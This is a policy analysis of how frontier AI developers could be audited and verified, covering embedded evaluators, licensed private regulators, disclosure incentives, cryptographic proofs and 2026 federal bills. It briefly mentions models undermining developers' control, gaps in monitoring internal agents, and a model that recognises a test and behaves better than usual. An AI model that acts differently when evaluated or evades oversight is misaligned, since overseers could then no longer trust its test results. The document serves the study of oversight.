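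The new system reduced these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly when the plant had not hired them, so the improvement didn't come from better firms joining the new system.

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, so many plants still broke the law. The estimated reduction also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. It fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the highest readings, although they give good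 reasons to think those readings were genuine.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution did jump when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts reinforce one another. For example, suppose an auditor would lose $3 million of future work from a client by reporting a violation. A false report has a 20% chance of being discovered, and discovery would cost the auditor $10 million in other business. Lying then has an expected cost of $2 million but saves $3 million, so an auditor that cares only about money would lie. If a regulator assigns the auditor instead, an honest report costs it no work, and the same 20% chance is enough to deter a lie. The client could still offer a bribe, but it would have to exceed $2 million.

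### How similar is AI auditing?

AI developers, like the plants in Gujarat, usually choose their own auditors and can decide not to invite them back. Even the White House accord, which gives its signatories until 31 December to hire an auditor, lets them choose which one.

Money may matter less in AI, because some of the leading evaluators are nonprofits. METR, for example, helped write the report on July's Hugging Face break-in without pay. But an unpaid evaluator still needs the developer's permission to see its models and records. If METR lost that access because of a harsh report, it could no longer do its work, much as a commercial auditor could lose a client over one. Paying AI auditors from a central pool would therefore not make them independent unless somebody also guaranteed their access.

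A developer may also want a stricter auditor than a factory does. The plants in Gujarat only needed a report to file, and the regulator trusted the reports so little that it barely reviewed them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presents outside assessments partly as a way to build trust, and a favourable report from an auditor known for leniency would build little. But a developer gains trust by choosing a strict auditor only if customers and officials can tell strict auditors from lenient ones, which is difficult when they can't see the evidence.

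Repeat checks would be harder in AI than in Gujarat, where an engineer could return to the same chimney and measure the same pollutant in the same way. A second AI auditor could rerun a test of hacking ability, but two honest auditors might disagree about whether a company monitors its internal models well enough. If officials linked pay to agreement on such questions, they might reward auditors for guessing what their colleagues would say. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a similar concern from Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, who said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

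Random assignment also requires a pool of auditors to choose from. The Gujarat experiment involved 42 audit firms in its first year. Far fewer organisations can assess a frontier AI model, and their staff often know people at the developers.

The most important difference may be the consequences of an honest report. Gujarat's regulator had cut off the electricity or water of about 10% of the plants in the year before the experiment, so plants had good reason to fear an accurate reading. California can fine a large developer that breaks its own safety framework, but not simply because an auditor finds one of its models dangerous. Honest AI audits might therefore change developers' behaviour less than honest pollution audits changed that of the dirtiest plants.

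### The embedded assessors of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access to the company. He compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made a similar pledge.

Evaluators had asked for this because testing a finished model reveals little about how a company built and used it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, so such tests could not have caught it. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model, and an evaluator can't inspect those by questioning the model.

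Anthropic started giving this kind of access to six METR employees in October. They have company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it does. It can't veto METR's reports but can require what it describes as narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

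Developers can still redact much of the evidence in an auditor's report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and describe which important evidence was missing.

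Readers of this report know more about its limits than readers of the June report did, but they have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, but an official can't examine that evidence and reach a different conclusion. The redactions may be unusually heavy because rivals would badly want to know how Anthropic speeds up its research.

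OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to undermine the company's control over them. The team will study training, testing and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower, six-week review of the company's own tests for behaviours such as deception and manipulation.

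The table compares the terms at the two companies. The OpenAI column draws on OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* and the assessors' announcements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Four organisations at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose all four |
| Payment and conflicts of interest | Anthropic says evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it financially | Assessors disclose conflicts and observe cooling-off periods |
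| Access | Employee-like access for six people | An agreed scope for each organisation, with on-site work |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Publication | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can ask for a delay |

Apollo Research also won the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. This could matter as much as the access itself, because a report of no problems means little unless readers know what the assessors could examine.

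NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers think OpenAI's programme falls far short of what Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them, but agrees that they don't have employee-level access. Each pilot lasts six weeks or four months, after which OpenAI can decide whether it wants the assessor back.

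SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. SE Gyges thinks the legal standards for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.

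The objection about METR's authority is more serious than the one about its ties to people who build frontier models. Almost anyone who understands these models well enough to audit them will have such ties, and a new organisation without them might miss more than METR does. But METR depends on Anthropic's continued consent, whereas a bank supervisor works for a government that can punish the bank. Anthropic would probably damage its reputation if it expelled METR after a critical report. The risk would be smaller if it let the arrangement lapse quietly, or if its redactions had left the public unsure what METR had found.

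Assessors who depend on a company's consent can still reveal unwelcome facts. In October 2026 a METR review found gaps in how OpenAI monitored its internal AI agents, and OpenAI then expanded that monitoring. But a developer with worse problems might never have invited METR in, so the companies that accept assessors may not be the ones that most need them.

### Licensed private regulators

A law could take some of this control away from developers. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that governments require AI companies to buy oversight from private regulators. (Clark works at Anthropic, which such a law would cover.) The government would decide what outcomes it wanted and license regulators that could achieve them. It would then audit the regulators' results. Companies could choose among the licensed regulators and switch between them.

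One of their examples is testing whether a frontier model could help someone make a biological weapon. A group of experts would license testing firms using a general standard, such as whether a firm's tests justify "high confidence" that attackers couldn't misuse a model in this way, and would make the standard more precise as they learned. Every frontier developer would have to hire a licensed firm by a set date.

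The private regulators would gain the most detailed knowledge. Officials would learn from several regulators instead of one developer, and each regulator would have a reason to report a rival that was too lax. A government might also find it easier to supervise five or ten regulators than 1,000 companies, although this advantage is small for frontier AI, which has few developers.

A developer could switch to another regulator, and the government could revoke a regulator's licence. Because developers could switch, a regulator could win business by being lenient, as in Gujarat. Hadfield and Clark rely on the threat of losing the licence to prevent this. They cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which had no formal government oversight, and the weak supervision of Boeing as examples of what can go wrong when governments don't make such threats credible.

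The threat is more credible where officials can measure results, for example by counting self-driving car accidents. Biological attacks are too rare for that, so officials would have to test some of the models themselves. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, objects that this would duplicate the private regulators' work. But officials might not need to repeat all of it. In Gujarat, a package of measures that included repeating only a fifth of the readings removed most false reports.

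Hadfield and Clark accept that a market of regulators would struggle if only two or three companies developed a particular type of AI, because each regulator needs several clients and must be at risk of losing them. The public might also learn little, since the basic design doesn't require regulators to publish what they find about each company. Hadfield and Clark warn that adding another layer could make regulation more opaque.

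*What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, by Hadfield and Freedman, describes a related proposal in which licensed "independent verification organizations" would design and run the tests themselves. A bill in Ohio would encourage developers to use these organizations by having courts presume that a verified developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Plaintiffs in negligence cases usually have to prove a lack of reasonable care already, but the presumption would make that harder for a plaintiff who knows far less about the model than its developer does.

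### Oversight in exchange for legal protection

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a similar exchange. Developers could choose to join a government-authorised private body, which would certify that they met a heightened standard of care. In return, they would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers misusing their models. Several bodies would compete, because Ball thinks nobody yet knows which approach to oversight works best.

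The private body would learn about its members' safety practices, and the government would learn what it could by supervising the body. Ball sees another benefit for the developers, who risk breaking competition law if they share safety research directly. A private body could pass the information between them.

Because membership is voluntary, developers' private knowledge of their own risks would affect which of them joined. Suppose certification costs $10 million. One developer expects to pay $5 million in damages for its customers' misuse, and another, with a riskier model, expects to pay $30 million. Only the second gains by joining. This is adverse selection, but it could benefit the public if the body made the riskier developer much safer. If the body was lax, the developer would avoid an expected $30 million in damages by paying $10 million, and victims would lose their compensation.

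A developer could drop its oversight body, but it would then lose its legal protection. The government could also withdraw a body's authorisation. According to Thomas, one member's safety failure could lead to this, and every other member would lose its protection too. Members would therefore have a reason to prefer a strict body and to watch one another, though this pressure would be weak in a body with only one or two members.

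This proposal could deprive the public of a source of information. People who sue a company in the United States can usually demand relevant internal documents, some of which become public during the case. If the law blocked lawsuits over customers' misuse, the public would depend more on what the private bodies chose to publish.

### An industry body with binding rules

Thomas proposes compulsory membership in a self-regulatory organisation like FINRA, the private body that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that already includes most leading developers, would become the equivalent body for AI and collect fees from its members. Congress would create a new agency to supervise it.

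Each developer would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by the agency. Staff on loan from the companies would help write the audit rules. The body could fine a developer, suspend one of its models or, in extreme cases, ban the developer from operating. Small changes, such as an update to a test, could take effect immediately, but the agency could reverse them. Larger changes would need the agency's approval after public comment.

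No developer could dismiss this overseer or leave for a more lenient one. But developers would sit on its board and could together weaken it from within. Thomas acknowledges that a body with about a dozen powerful members would need strong safeguards, including independent directors, whistleblower protection and an agency willing to intervene. He also thinks its small membership would make it easier to watch, since a fraudster can hide more easily among thousands of brokers than among a dozen developers.

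The public could read and comment on proposed rules, but it would see test results only if the rules required developers or the body to publish them. Thomas suggests that the rules could require companies to disclose their safety protocols. The public would then know what a developer had promised to do, but not how well it had worked.

This body would be unusually well placed to learn what safety measures cost, because engineers from rival companies would help write its rules and could challenge one another's figures. But the members could agree to exaggerate those costs to the agency, although a member that wanted a strict rule to bind its rivals would have a reason to refuse.

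## Would transparent verification weaken the developers' position?

Every auditing scheme requires officials to trust somebody's account of what happened inside the company. Transparent verification would reduce that need by letting outsiders inspect the method behind a company's claim, while the company revealed only as much of its secrets as the check required. Some developers would gain from this, even though it may seem to hurt them.

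### Who gains from an inspection?

In the earlier example, a safeguard is worth $10 million to the public and costs the developer either $4 million or $14 million. The regulator mandates it only when p, the probability that it costs $14 million, is below 0.6. Suppose the example also includes an inspector who can find out the true cost.

Without an inspection, the regulator would impose no mandate at p = 0.7. An inspection, like a trial, is worth up to 1.8 to society because it has a 30% chance of leading to a worthwhile mandate. A low-cost developer would resist the inspection, while a high-cost developer would be indifferent because it avoids the mandate either way.

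At p = 0.3, the regulator would mandate the safeguard if there were no inspection. An inspection has a 30% chance of finding that the cost is 14, which would spare society a net loss of 4, so it is worth up to 1.2. A high-cost developer would welcome the inspection because it would save 14, while a low-cost developer would pay 4 with or without it.

The two cases differ only in the regulator's default, since the costs and the information hidden from the regulator are the same. A low-cost developer gains from officials' ignorance if they do nothing when unsure, while a high-cost developer suffers from it if they act. The burden of proof therefore also determines which developers will fight verification.

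A legislature can set that burden directly. At p = 0.7, it could require the safeguard from every developer that fails to prove its cost is 14. If proof were free, a high-cost developer would prove its cost and be exempt, while a low-cost one would have to install the safeguard. Society would gain the full 1.8 without inspecting any developer.

The same rule does harm if no developer can prove its costs, because it then becomes a mandate for everyone, with an expected loss of 1. It also does harm if proof is too expensive. If proof costs 3, a high-cost developer will pay for it to avoid spending 14. There is a 70% chance that the developer has high costs, so society spends an average of 2.1 on proof to gain 1.8. Reversing the burden beats doing nothing only if proof costs less than about 2.6.

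No inspector can verify a forecast of what a future rule would cost. Most existing technical verification methods check facts about models, so they would help more in disputes about danger than about cost.

### When silence gives a company away

In 1981, two economists separately showed that companies will, under some conditions, reveal their secrets even when no law requires it. Sanford Grossman did so in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*.

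Suppose a developer's safeguards deserve a score of 3, 6 or 9, each equally likely, and only the developer knows which. It can prove its score at no cost or say nothing, but it can't fake a proof. It wants officials to think the score is as high as possible.

If every developer stayed silent, officials would assume each had the average score, 6. A developer with a 9 would do better by proving it. Officials would then realise that a silent developer must have a 3 or a 6 and would assume 4.5, so a developer with a 6 would have a reason to prove its score too. Only a developer with a 3 would still stay silent, and officials could infer its score. Economists call this process unravelling.

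Unravelling stops early when proof is costly. If proving a score costs 2 points, a developer with a 9 still proves it and is left with 7. A developer with a 6 would be left with 4, less than the 4.5 it gets for silence, so it stays silent, as does the developer with a 3. If proof costs 4 points, even the developer with a 9 stays silent.

For an AI developer, much of the downside of disclosure is the risk of helping rivals or attackers. Anthropic gave the risk of helping rivals as its reason for removing much of the evidence from METR's October report. Most of the companies that made the White House commitments didn't say how they protected their model weights, but it would be unfair to treat every such silence as an admission of poor security. The best argument for transparent verification is probably that if a company could prove its claim without exposing the secret behind it, officials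 could reasonably become more suspicious of companies that refused.

The result also depends on officials being sceptical of silence. If they keep assuming a score of 6 whenever a developer says nothing, a developer with a 3 gets credit for a 6, and a developer with a 6 has no reason to prove its score.

A company may also have nothing to disclose because it never ran the test. Suppose half of all developers, whatever their true score, have no result and can't prove it, while those with results of 6 or 9 publish them. Officials can't tell whether a silent developer is hiding a low score or has no result, so their best estimate of its score rises to 5.25. A developer with a 3 can therefore stay silent and be rated 2.25 points above its true score.

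A law requiring developers to publish every test result they have would expose a developer that was withholding a bad one. It would also give developers that expect a bad score a reason to skip the test, which is the incentive Ball and Ramakrishnan warn about. A duty to disclose results therefore works much better alongside a duty to run the tests.

### What the technology can prove

A secure computing environment is an isolated part of a processor, designed to keep even the machine's operator from reading what is inside. It can also issue a signed record of which program it ran. A developer can load its secret model, an evaluator can load its secret questions, and both receive the score without seeing the other's input. Evaluators need secrecy as much as developers do, because a developer that saw the questions could train its model to answer them.

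OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, completed a pilot of this method with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. Beers and Toner (2025) describe it in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*. The participants used harmless stand-ins, with GPT-2 (a small model that OpenAI released in 2019) replacing a frontier model and public biology questions replacing secret ones. The pilot showed that a developer and a government tester could run an evaluation together without exchanging their files. It did not test the method on a frontier model, which needs many processors working together, or against a participant trying to cheat.

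Cheating is a serious concern because the company being examined may own the computer. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracts secret keys from processors of this kind with equipment costing less than $1,000. Outside hackers would rarely have the physical access the attack requires, but a developer with its own data centre would.

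Cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust the hardware. The developer first publishes a short code, or "fingerprint", that commits it to one exact set of weights without revealing them. It can then produce a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that this model gave a particular answer and reveals nothing else about the weights. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports generating such a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, 2,000 test questions would take about three weeks on one machine, and frontier models are far larger. More machines and better methods would shorten this, but the technique seems better suited to spot checks than to a whole evaluation.

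Of these methods, controlled access is the one that officials and evaluators actually use on frontier models. The developer lets selected people examine a model or its records under agreed conditions, as OpenAI did when it gave the UK institute four days with GPT-6.2 Astra. These examiners can follow up a suspicious result, read internal messages or notice that a monitoring system does not cover some of the company's models. A cryptographic proof would not have found the gaps that METR found at OpenAI in October, because nobody had yet specified what the proof should check. But readers have to trust the examiners' findings, and the developer can withdraw access.

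### A genuine result from the wrong test

A developer could prove that it ran a test and still leave officials with little idea of whether its model is safe. A cryptographic proof could confirm the refusal rate that OpenAI reported for Astra, but not that the company's set of jailbreaks was realistic or that the rate is good enough.

A proof might not show that the published run was typical. If a developer tests six slightly different versions of a safeguard and proves only the best result, every statement it makes is true, but the score is partly luck. Officials could prevent this by making developers register each run before it starts and account for every run afterwards. They could also require the public version of the model to have the same fingerprint as the tested version.

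Choosing the right test is harder, and better cryptography won't help much. If OpenAI and the UK institute had attached proofs to their contrasting results on whether GPT-6 Astra stays within its authorised scope, readers would have known that both results were genuine. They would still have needed to decide which test was closer to the situations that worried them.

For some dangers, nobody has a good test yet. The Washington Examiner commentary *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that testers can learn a lot by attacking a model but cannot tell when they have tested enough to call it safe. It supports a market of licensed private verifiers largely because that would attract money and talent to the science of measurement. On this view, governments should pay people to invent verification, and a law that relied on it today would rely on tests that don't exist.

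### Making bad models unprofitable to submit

Even a good test gives uncertain results, because a regulator can ask a model only a limited number of questions. A bad model may pass by luck, and its developer, who knows more about it than the regulator does, can decide whether that chance is worth taking. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) try to make developers of bad models unwilling to seek approval.

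In their mechanism, a developer pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence. The licence caps the price the developer can charge, and the cap depends on how the model performs on a sample of tests. The regulator has to design the licences so that a developer whose model breaks the rule cannot expect to recover its fee under any of them, while one whose model complies can expect a profit under at least one.

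Suppose a rule requires a model to refuse more than 90% of dangerous requests, and the developer pays a $10 million fee. The regulator tests the model on 20 randomly chosen requests. Under the licence, the developer can earn $82 million if the model refuses all 20 and nothing otherwise. A model that refuses exactly 90% of dangerous requests has a 12% chance of passing, so its developer can expect to earn about $10 million, which only covers the fee. A model that refuses 80% has about a 1% chance of passing, and its developer can expect to lose about $9 million. A model that refuses 99% has an 82% chance of passing, so its developer can expect to earn about $67 million before the fee.

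The regulator doesn't have to find out what the developer knows, because the developer acts on that knowledge when it chooses whether to pay the fee, much as a firm does when it chooses among Baron and Myerson's prices and subsidies. The burden of proof has also moved to the developer, which gets nothing unless it makes a submission.

Singh and colleagues prove that licences like these exist only for some rules. Apart from a technical condition about borderline cases, the requirement is that any random mixture of non-compliant models is also non-compliant. Otherwise a developer can combine two non-compliant models into one product that passes.

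An ordinary checklist can fail this condition. Suppose a rule requires a product to refuse more than 90% of dangerous requests about hacking and more than 90% of those about biology. One model refuses 100% of the hacking requests but only 84% of the biology ones, and another does the reverse, so both break the rule. If the developer sends each request to one of the two at random, the product refuses 92% in each subject and complies with the rule. The developer has improved neither model, and someone who wants help with biology can keep asking until the model that is weaker on biology answers.

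The regulator could close the loophole by treating every product that could be such a mixture as non-compliant. In this example, that would mean requiring an average above 95% across the two subjects. But an honest developer with a single model that refuses 92% in each would then fail too, although it meets the rule as the legislature wrote it. Singh and colleagues describe this as a way for regulators to find out, before adopting a rule, whether they can enforce it without driving compliant companies away.

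The mechanism needs someone to stop developers from releasing models without a licence, because Singh and colleagues' licences only change what a developer can expect to earn. A price cap would have little effect on a model that a company uses only internally. The mechanism also works only for risks that show up in the test sample. A model that gives catastrophic help once in a million requests will pass a test of 1,000 requests 99.9% of the time, and a model that recognises the test may behave better than usual. Singh and colleagues' experiments covered rules about fairness and about models that rely on misleading features of their data, where failures are much more common.

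The regulator would also have to know how much a licence is worth. If an AI developer could earn benefits that the cap didn't cover, such as a higher share price after an approval, it might submit a bad model even if it expected to lose money on sales. The developer would know more about those benefits than the regulator would, so part of the old problem would return.

### What would developers still control?

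Verification would leave developers with considerable influence over what others measure. Their engineers usually encounter a new capability first and design the first tests for it. If verifiers adopt those tests, a developer can shape the evidence without misreporting any of it. Anthropic's thresholds for automated AI research, for example, depend on how the company describes and measures work that happens mostly inside AI companies.

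Someone also has to interpret a verified number. A 1% failure rate might be excellent for a safeguard that blocks insults but intolerable for one that blocks instructions for making nerve agents. The acceptable rate depends on how many people will try to get past the safeguard, how much harm each could do and what other obstacles they would face. Officials can answer some of these questions better than developers can, particularly those about criminals and hostile states, but they may still ask the developer's staff to explain the result.

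Developers also decide what to build. Verification normally starts once there is a model to examine, months after the developer chose its purpose, size and training methods. By the time officials have solid evidence of a danger, the developer may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the model, and customers may be waiting for it. Officials may then be more reluctant to refuse approval than they would have been to discourage the project at the start.

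Verification would not reduce the influence developers gain from sources that do not depend on secrets, such as campaign spending. A verified test report might still matter at the next election, because a legislator who had ignored it could no longer claim that nobody had known about its findings.

### Who would design the checks?

If developers write the rules of verification, they could lose control over information about their systems but gain control over how those systems are checked. They are well qualified to write the rules because they know what their systems record and which tests are practical, but they also know better than anyone which checks their own models would pass.

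Both leading American developers have proposed federal systems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's proposal because the federal testing centre would have to evaluate a model before release but couldn't block it. If the centre missed a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Uncertainty about a model would therefore delay its release only until the deadline, when the burden of proof would shift in the developer's favour. The centre's staffing would limit how strict the system could be.

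Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic circulated among legislators in confidence until Politico obtained it in October. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from the developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine developers periodically and would have to report any imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, but this rule wouldn't settle who gets hired next time. The bill would also override some state laws.

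Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, says Anthropic's draft bill would arguably make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. He thinks the company's business interests influenced the draft. Anthropic responded that the draft contained the same proposals it had openly advocated since June.

The word "imminent" shows how a developer could benefit from drafting such a rule. Anthropic has a better idea than any legislator of how often a test result would justify that word, because it has seen how much its evaluators usually leave unresolved. There is no evidence that it chose the word for that reason, and California's law already contained much of the same language. Legislators could address the problem by asking the company which of its past models, if any, the provision would have let the government block.

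A transparent system has some protection against this kind of control, because outsiders can inspect the method and object to it. Critics attacked Anthropic's draft within days of reading it. But they could read it only because it leaked, and even a method open to inspection can be too technical for most people to judge. Hardware could give some developers another advantage. Google trains frontier models and designs the chips it trains them on, so a system that relied on secure processors would need an outsider to check Google's chips.

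In a letter to senators on 16 September, organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), public interest groups asked for binding rules set by the government and for mandatory, independent audits. They complained that voluntary transparency goes only as far as the companies allow. If the government set the standards, developers could not choose an easy test, but officials would still need enough expertise to choose a good one.

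### Who must prove what under the federal bills?

By early December 2026, Congress was considering three main proposals for frontier AI, none of which had become law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and give the government some power to block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* and note that none would override stronger state laws. The proposals differ most in what happens when the evidence is inconclusive.

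| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the developer | Licensed private verifiers | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| What must happen before release | No government approval | The government must approve the model | The model must meet government safety standards |
| What happens if officials are unsure | The developer can release the model unless officials can justify an emergency order | The model waits for approval | The commerce secretary decides whether to block it |

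The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three bills. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original with four colleagues on 23 July. It went to committee the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Trahan has since revised it, but Obernolte has not yet formally supported the revision. Hashim and colleagues describe the revised bill as the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

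The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026) would let private verifiers choose the tests. To get a licence, a verifier must propose its own benchmarks and methods, and officials must find every part of its plan adequate. The verifier then judges whether a very large developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as a level outweighed by the model's expected benefits. A developer is "very large" if it has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years.

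This definition of acceptable risk would give developers a lot to dispute. Estimates of a model's future benefits are at least as uncertain as estimates of its dangers, and the developer would probably supply most of the sales forecasts and customer data behind the benefit estimates. A verifier could confirm every test result and still approve a risky model because it believed an optimistic forecast.

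The verifiers would have strong reasons to be careful, though. Officials would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be too risky, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Developers could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). Congress's auditors would report every year on whether the verifiers remained independent of the industry.

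The July text also has a weakness that became visible only later. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it lets officials raise that threshold but not lower it. Officials who learned in December that most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below the threshold would have had to go back to Congress to extend the law to them.

The MONITOR Act would put the burden of proof on developers. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced it on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. In September, Schiff (2026) had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that independent monitors inside AI companies were one of the most promising ideas and that only a law could make every company accept them. Since his bill would require approval before release, a developer with a safe model would lose money every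 week until it could prove the model was safe. Like the high-cost developer at p = 0.3, it would have a strong reason to want quick, reliable tests.

The SAFE AI Act, sponsored by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, would rely least on private parties. Government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and before it released them. Maloy said that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide use (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The bill would also let the federal testing centre limit how fast a developer's models gained capabilities, which would give officials some say over what developers build as well as what they sell.

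Senators have debated a lighter option, which would let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). Developers would have to provide this proof only when asked, and officials would need some reason to ask.

Suppose evaluators think there is a 30% chance that a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and they can't learn more before its planned release. Under the MONITOR Act, officials could simply withhold approval. Under the SAFE AI Act, the secretary could block the model if it seemed unacceptably dangerous. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the secretary would have to argue that a 30% chance amounted to an imminent catastrophic risk, and the developer would have a strong incentive to dispute that.

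If the office that approved models under a strict burden of proof had too few experts, it might delay safe ones for months, and developers could then persuade Congress to add a deadline like the one in OpenAI's proposal. Hashim and colleagues' main objection to the SAFE AI Act is also about timing. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would take effect in July 2028. The secretary's emergency powers would begin almost at once, but until the evaluators arrived, officials would probably depend on the developers for much of the evidence needed to use those powers.
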